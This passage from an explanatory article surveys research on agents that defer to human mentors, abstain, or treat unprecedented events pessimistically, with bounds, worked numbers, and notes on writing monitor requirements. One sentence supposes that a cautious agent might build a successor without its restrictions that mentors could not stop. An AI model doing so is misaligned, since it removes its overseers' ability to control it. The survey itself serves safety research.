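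3. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will turn left with probability 70% and right with probability 30%, while another gives each direction 50%. The agent then turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks for help with probability 20%. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent will ask the demonstrator goes to zero. They also prove an upper limit on the probability, under the agent, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. These results hold in any environment, but the demonstrator's true policy must be on the agent's list of candidate policies, which can be countably infinite.

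In a toy example, the agent recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency and had about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients requested a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so the agent asked for help on about 4% of requests. The task was made easier by including the true demonstrator among the possible models.

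### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use distance to decide when an agent should ask a mentor for help. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ on input $x$. The overall probability of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these over all $T$ steps. They want the gap between the agent's overall probability and the mentor's to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps.

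Their main assumption is that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action on $x$, then for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

For instance, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also be fairly safe for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 mm.

Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice on one.

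Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1 and there are 10,000 sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps gets information on at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess on about 900,000 inputs and gets half of them wrong. In the construction, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000, so the chance that 450,000 wrong guesses cause none is about 1 in 77,000.

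A positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make. A finite VC dimension also suffices if the inputs aren't too concentrated.

The agent learns a default policy by occasionally asking the mentor questions at random. Before taking the action this policy proposes, it finds the nearest earlier input on which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The default policy limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the risk from each disagreement.

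The 2025 follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduces the number of questions and extends the result to agents that seek long-term reward. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the gap in the probability of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. A catastrophe can cost the reward from all $T$ steps, so the total loss of reward compared with the mentor grows roughly as

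$$T\cdot T^{-1/(2n+2)}=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} .$$

The bound on the number of questions grows at the same rate. The table shows the resulting values for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Growth of the bound | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 3% |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 53% |
| 100 | $T^{201/202}$ | 93% |

With ten dimensions, reducing the share to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. An initial dataset could help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything from questions.

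The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, which *Safe Learning* compares to having a perfect novelty detector. The guarantee therefore assumes that the detector never misses a novel input. If a detector classifies a distant input as familiar, the agent follows its default policy there, and nothing keeps the risk of a mistake small.

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so their strength is limited by how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

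### Acting without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider what an agent can do alone, since giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical. The agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting is better than abstaining at one known, familiar point, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Acting at a distance $d$ from that point therefore always loses less than $Ld$.

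The agent acts only within a limited distance of the familiar point, and stops acting in areas where it has found acting to be harmful. If inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average shortfall compared with the best choices goes to zero, though very slowly when there are many dimensions. If every input is far from the familiar point, no agent can guarantee this, because it can't test whether acting is worthwhile without risking a huge loss.

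Abstaining earns zero from every state by assumption, so the model suits a trading program that can decline a trade, but it doesn't suit the car.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent cautious by having it treat rewards as low as $-L$ as possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. A safe mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted average future reward, weighted towards the near future, falls to $-1$ or below. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its prediction is at most $1-(L+1)q$. With $L=1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

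After a long run of good rewards, the agent considers such a loss unlikely in ordinary situations. An unprecedented event makes it plausible again, because past rewards don't rule out a world in which that event is disastrous. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is never the first to trigger an event $E$, and leaves that to a mentor, if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. The expected number of times that the mentor takes over for safety is at most

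$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w ,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the agent values the future and $w$ is the prior probability it gives to the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with time, but it can be large. With $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w$ of one in a million, it is about 1.4 million. Protection against events that take 20 more bits to describe requires an $L$ about a million times larger, which raises the limit by the same factor. The mentor also takes over at random times to explore, with decreasing frequency.

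The agent treats beneficial novelty the same way as dangerous novelty, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

No computer can run the ideal agent, so any real version would need an approximate predictor. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that the agent's own choices can lead it to situations where the approximation is poor. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted value of a policy is at most

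$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the predictor's average excess error in training, in bits, and $\delta$ is the probability that the agent reaches a situation more than $c$ times as common under its policy as in training. Even if $\delta$ is zero, a $c$ of 100 and an $\eta$ of 0.001 allow an error of 0.19.

On a scale from $-1{,}000$ to 1, that is about 186 points, while the mentor's trigger is only two points below the maximum. Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold that never skips a deferral the ideal agent would make, but with an error of 186 points, it would make the agent defer every time. Suwandi also shows that an approximate agent can defer at the right moments and still cause an event that the ideal agent would avoid, because it may choose different actions when it doesn't defer.

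### Writing a requirement for the monitor

Safety documents have to state these conditions in a form an assessor can test. Hodge and colleagues quote an assessment that the safety challenges of autonomous systems are "not adequately addressed by current safety management practices and standards".

Their template for a numerical requirement leaves both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate to the developer. A detection rate also means little unless the requirement specifies which novel inputs the rate covers.

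For the car, a testable requirement could list particular kinds of obstacle, weather and camera fault, and set a maximum miss rate for each. At 108 km/h, it could count any flag raised less than 90 metres from an obstacle as a miss. A medical requirement could list scanners and tissue types, but it would also need to state how many flagged scans the pathologists can read each day and how accurately they read them. Hodge and colleagues also want developers to plan the immediate response to each alert, assess its impact and decide how to fix the cause. They want the system to log evidence that its safety requirements no longer hold, which can invalidate the safety case after deployment.
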